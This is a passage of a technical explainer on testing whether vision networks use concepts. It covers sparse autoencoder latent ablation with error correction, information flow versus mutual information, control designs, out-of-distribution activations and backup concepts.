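Sparse autoencoders make it possible to remove a concept that no single neuron represents. But the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, x̂, never exactly matches the original x. If the analyst sets a latent to zero and passes the resulting reconstruction to the rest of the network, the output can change because of the reconstruction error alone.

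Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this with six steps:

1. Encode the activations x as latents z, and rebuild them as x̂.
2. Save the error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the chosen latent, giving z′.
4. Rebuild the activations from z′, giving x̂′.
5. Add the error back, so that x′ = x̂′ + e.
6. Run the rest of the model on x and on x′, and compare the outputs.

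Most of the terms cancel. If D_k is the column of D that belongs to latent k, the result is

x′ = x + (z′_k − z_k) D_k

Ablating the latent therefore subtracts z_k D_k and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Stevens and colleagues applied the method to general-purpose encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, with a separate task model on top. They report that changing latents for bird markings changed the predicted species in predictable ways. In a task that labels every region of an image, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without disturbing the other parts of the scene. Such a test shows what the encoder and task model use together, and a different task model might not use the same latent.

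Olson and colleagues extended latent interventions to Stable Diffusion to test whether latents could steer the images it generates. Their results are evidence about how latents influence a generator, which has no class logits to compare.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a ConvNeXt that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the network's final 7 × 7 grid of activations. Sharma then chose eight latents that were easy to interpret, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was most active.

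The experiment compared two ways of removing a concept. The first blurred the patch of the photograph where the latent was active, or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, with a random patch or block blurred as the control. The second set the latent to zero, with a random latent zeroed as the control. Sharma passed the autoencoder's reconstructed activations to the classifier and measured each drop relative to the autoencoder's output with no latent removed, so the reconstruction error did not count as an effect.

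| Intervention | Drop in the true class's logit | Drop for the random control | Predictions changed | Changed by the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero the latent at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Zero the latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The latents pointed to important parts of the photographs, but removing the latents themselves had little effect. A logit drop of 0.098 lowers the odds of the true class by about 9% if the other logits stay the same, which barely changes a probability already close to 1.

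The clearest case is a latent for the fairings that cover an aircraft's wing-flap tracks. Of the eight latents, blurring the block around this one had the largest effect, lowering the logit by 5.846 and changing 54% of predictions. Removing it everywhere had the smallest effect, lowering the logit by 0.012. Blurring removes everything the network could detect in that area, including shapes and edges that other latents represent, so it tests the region rather than the concept. Similarly, if covering the fingers in a photograph of a fish lowered the fish logit, an analyst could not conclude that the network uses a "fingers" latent.

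The random-latent control is weaker than it looks because most latents in a sparse autoencoder are zero at any given position, and setting those to zero changes nothing. We would expect a control drop of 0.000 if the random latents were mostly inactive. Removing other latents that are equally active on the same images would be more informative. The eight hand-picked latents may also be unrepresentative, so the study does not show that single latents are generally unimportant.

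A change in the output also does not reveal what the latent means. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, point out that two latents can be active on nearly the same patches but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. They multiply a latent's activation by a factor γ, and add only the resulting change to the original activations:

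x′ = x + (γ − 1) z_k D_k

Setting γ to 0 gives the same ablation that Stevens and colleagues use. A separate decoder turns the edited activations back into an image, so a person can see what disappears when the latent is weakened and what grows when it is strengthened.

Gu and colleagues tested how well these images explain 1,000 latents. They gave a language model evidence about a latent and asked which of two new images would activate it more, so chance accuracy was 50%. For DINOv3 on a dataset of North American birds, accuracy was 66.3% when the language model was given only the images that activated the latent most, and 68.2% when it was also given the edited images. Adding images with low activations instead raised accuracy to 73.0%, and using all three kinds of evidence raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, however, adding the edited images to the top ones lowered accuracy for DINOv3 from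 74.7% to 71.4%. The method seems most useful when classes differ in fine details. For a concept shared by fish and instruments, it is probably better to start by comparing images with high and low activations.

### When mutual information measures causal influence

A mutual information score does measure cause in the special case where the experimenter sets the factor independently of everything else that affects the output.

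Suppose a network classifies an animal as a zebra exactly when its mane is upright, whether or not it has stripes. In the photographs, half of the animals have stripes, half have upright manes, and the two features agree 90% of the time. Stripes then have 0.531 bits of mutual information with the predicted class. Now suppose an experimenter generates new images, tossing one coin to decide on the stripes and another to decide on the mane. The mutual information falls to zero for stripes and is 1 bit for the mane. Because the stripes are now independent of the mane, any information they still carried about the predicted class would have to come from their own effect on the prediction.

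O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, prove a general version of this. They use a measure called information flow, which replaces the probabilities observed in the data with those that result from an intervention:

I(C → Y) = Σ p(c) Σ p(y | do(c)) log₂ ( p(y | do(c)) / p*(y) )

Here do(c) means that the experimenter sets C to the value c, and p*(y) is the average of p(y | do(c)) over the values of C. If C is independent of all the other factors behind the image, observing the value c and setting C to c give the same probabilities for Y, so information flow equals ordinary mutual information.

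O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train a model that generates images from a few independent factors. Training rewards some of the factors for having high mutual information with Y, which here is the classifier's output, not the class label. It also rewards the full set of factors for producing images like those in the dataset. They warn that the causal interpretation depends on their model of how the images arise.

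The result applies to features of the image, such as stripes, but not necessarily to concepts inside the network. Even if coin tosses decided which animals had stripes, neurons A and B would still be identical and so have the same scores. To compare the neurons, the experimenter has to randomise their activations one at a time. For each image, a coin toss sets A to 0 or 1 while B keeps its normal value, and the experimenter records the predicted class. The experimenter then repeats this with A and B swapped.

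| Neuron set by coin toss | Information about the prediction if the output reads only A | Information if the output reads the larger of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.311 bits |
| B | 0 bits | 0.311 bits |

This test distinguishes the used copy from the unused one. It also detects both neurons in the network with a backup. Removing either neuron had no effect there because the other was still on, but turning A on has an effect when B is off.

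A concept can still score zero when the network uses it. In the earlier example, where the network outputs whether the sum of two digits is odd, randomising either digit concept alone gives 0 bits. The experimenter would have to randomise both together to detect that the network uses them.

### A test for a shared concept

An analyst can combine removal and addition to test whether a network uses one concept for two classes. For the concept that is active on 80% of fish and 80% of instruments, the test could work like this:

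1. Collect images that played no part in finding the concept. For each class, separate those where the concept is active from those where it is inactive.
2. Remove the concept from the active images, using x′ = x − z_k D_k for a latent. Record the change in the fish logit on fish images and the change in the instrument logit on instrument images.
3. Do the same with about 100 control concepts from the same layer. They should be active on the same images, and removing them should change the activations by a similar amount.
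4. Add the concept to the inactive images, at a strength that is typical of images where it is active. Record the same logits, and repeat the step with the controls.

Logits are better than accuracy here because removing a concept can change them without changing the predicted class. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the analyst should subtract the average logit of the other classes from the logit of interest. Comparing the same image before and after the removal keeps the number of images manageable. If the change varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.5, 80 images give an average that is accurate to about ±0.11.

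The controls show whether any change of this size would have had the same effect, which a random latent can't show. It also helps to include some controls with similar one-versus-rest scores for fish. If removing those lowers the fish logit just as much, the concept is only one of many that matter for fish.

The table shows four hypothetical results. Suppose that 95% of the controls change the logits by less than 0.10 in either direction.

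| Interpretation | Remove: fish logit | Remove: instrument logit | Add: fish logit | Add: instrument logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for both classes | −0.60 | −0.50 | +0.55 | +0.45 |
| Used only for fish | −0.60 | −0.02 | +0.55 | +0.03 |
| Used for both, with a backup | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| No sign of use | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The one-versus-rest scores and lifts could be the same in all four rows. The images in step 4 should include fish and instruments without the concept, as well as other classes such as clocks. A network might count hands as evidence for a fish only when it also detects scales, in which case adding hands to a picture of a clock would have no effect.

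### Activations the network has never met

Both removal and addition can produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, and the network's response to those may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The replacement value also matters. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing filters at their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that the average can be a value that hardly ever occurs. If a concept has an activation of 3 on 20% of images and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.6, which no image has. However, Amjad and colleagues found a few cases where their networks performed slightly better with the average than with zero.

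A common value can also be part of an unusual combination. Zero is normal for a "hands" latent, but perhaps not while latents for fingers, wrists and sleeves are all active. The fish logit could then fall because the combination is odd rather than because the network has lost evidence for a fish. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues make the same point about inputs. A loan applicant would gain nothing from learning that a negative number of late payments would have led to approval.

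Adding a concept is riskier than removing one because it puts the concept where the network did not detect it. The analyst can reduce the risk by copying activation values from real images and adding the concept in small steps. If the fish logit rises steadily over the normal range, the result is fairly convincing. If the logit changes only when the activation reaches five times its usual maximum, the effect is probably irrelevant to ordinary photographs. Matched controls also help because they should cause about as much general disruption as the concept being tested.

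### Backup concepts

Backup copies cause the opposite error, making a concept the network uses look unimportant. Some training methods may encourage such copies. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training, and Morcos and colleagues note that a network could become robust to this by copying the same information to several places.

Amjad and colleagues had to remove roughly the 250 most informative neurons from the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks before the networks lost their ability to classify, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. An analyst would have learned very little by removing any one of them.

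The best check is to remove a latent together with its likely backups. To find them, an analyst could look for other latents that are active on the same fish and instrument images and add little information about the class once the first latent is known. If removing either of two latents alone lowers the fish logit by 0.03, but removing both lowers it by 0.60, each can compensate for the loss of the other. Removing a larger group does more damage whatever the latents represent, so the controls should be groups of the same size.

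Backups could also explain why suppressing Flovik's tower feature hardly affected accuracy for churches. The network might not use the feature for churches, or it might still recognise them from other evidence, such as windows and crosses. Measuring the church logit with and without the feature would show whether it contributes too little to change the predictions. Adding the feature to photographs of churches without towers would show whether it can count as evidence for a church when nothing else in the image supplies the same cue.
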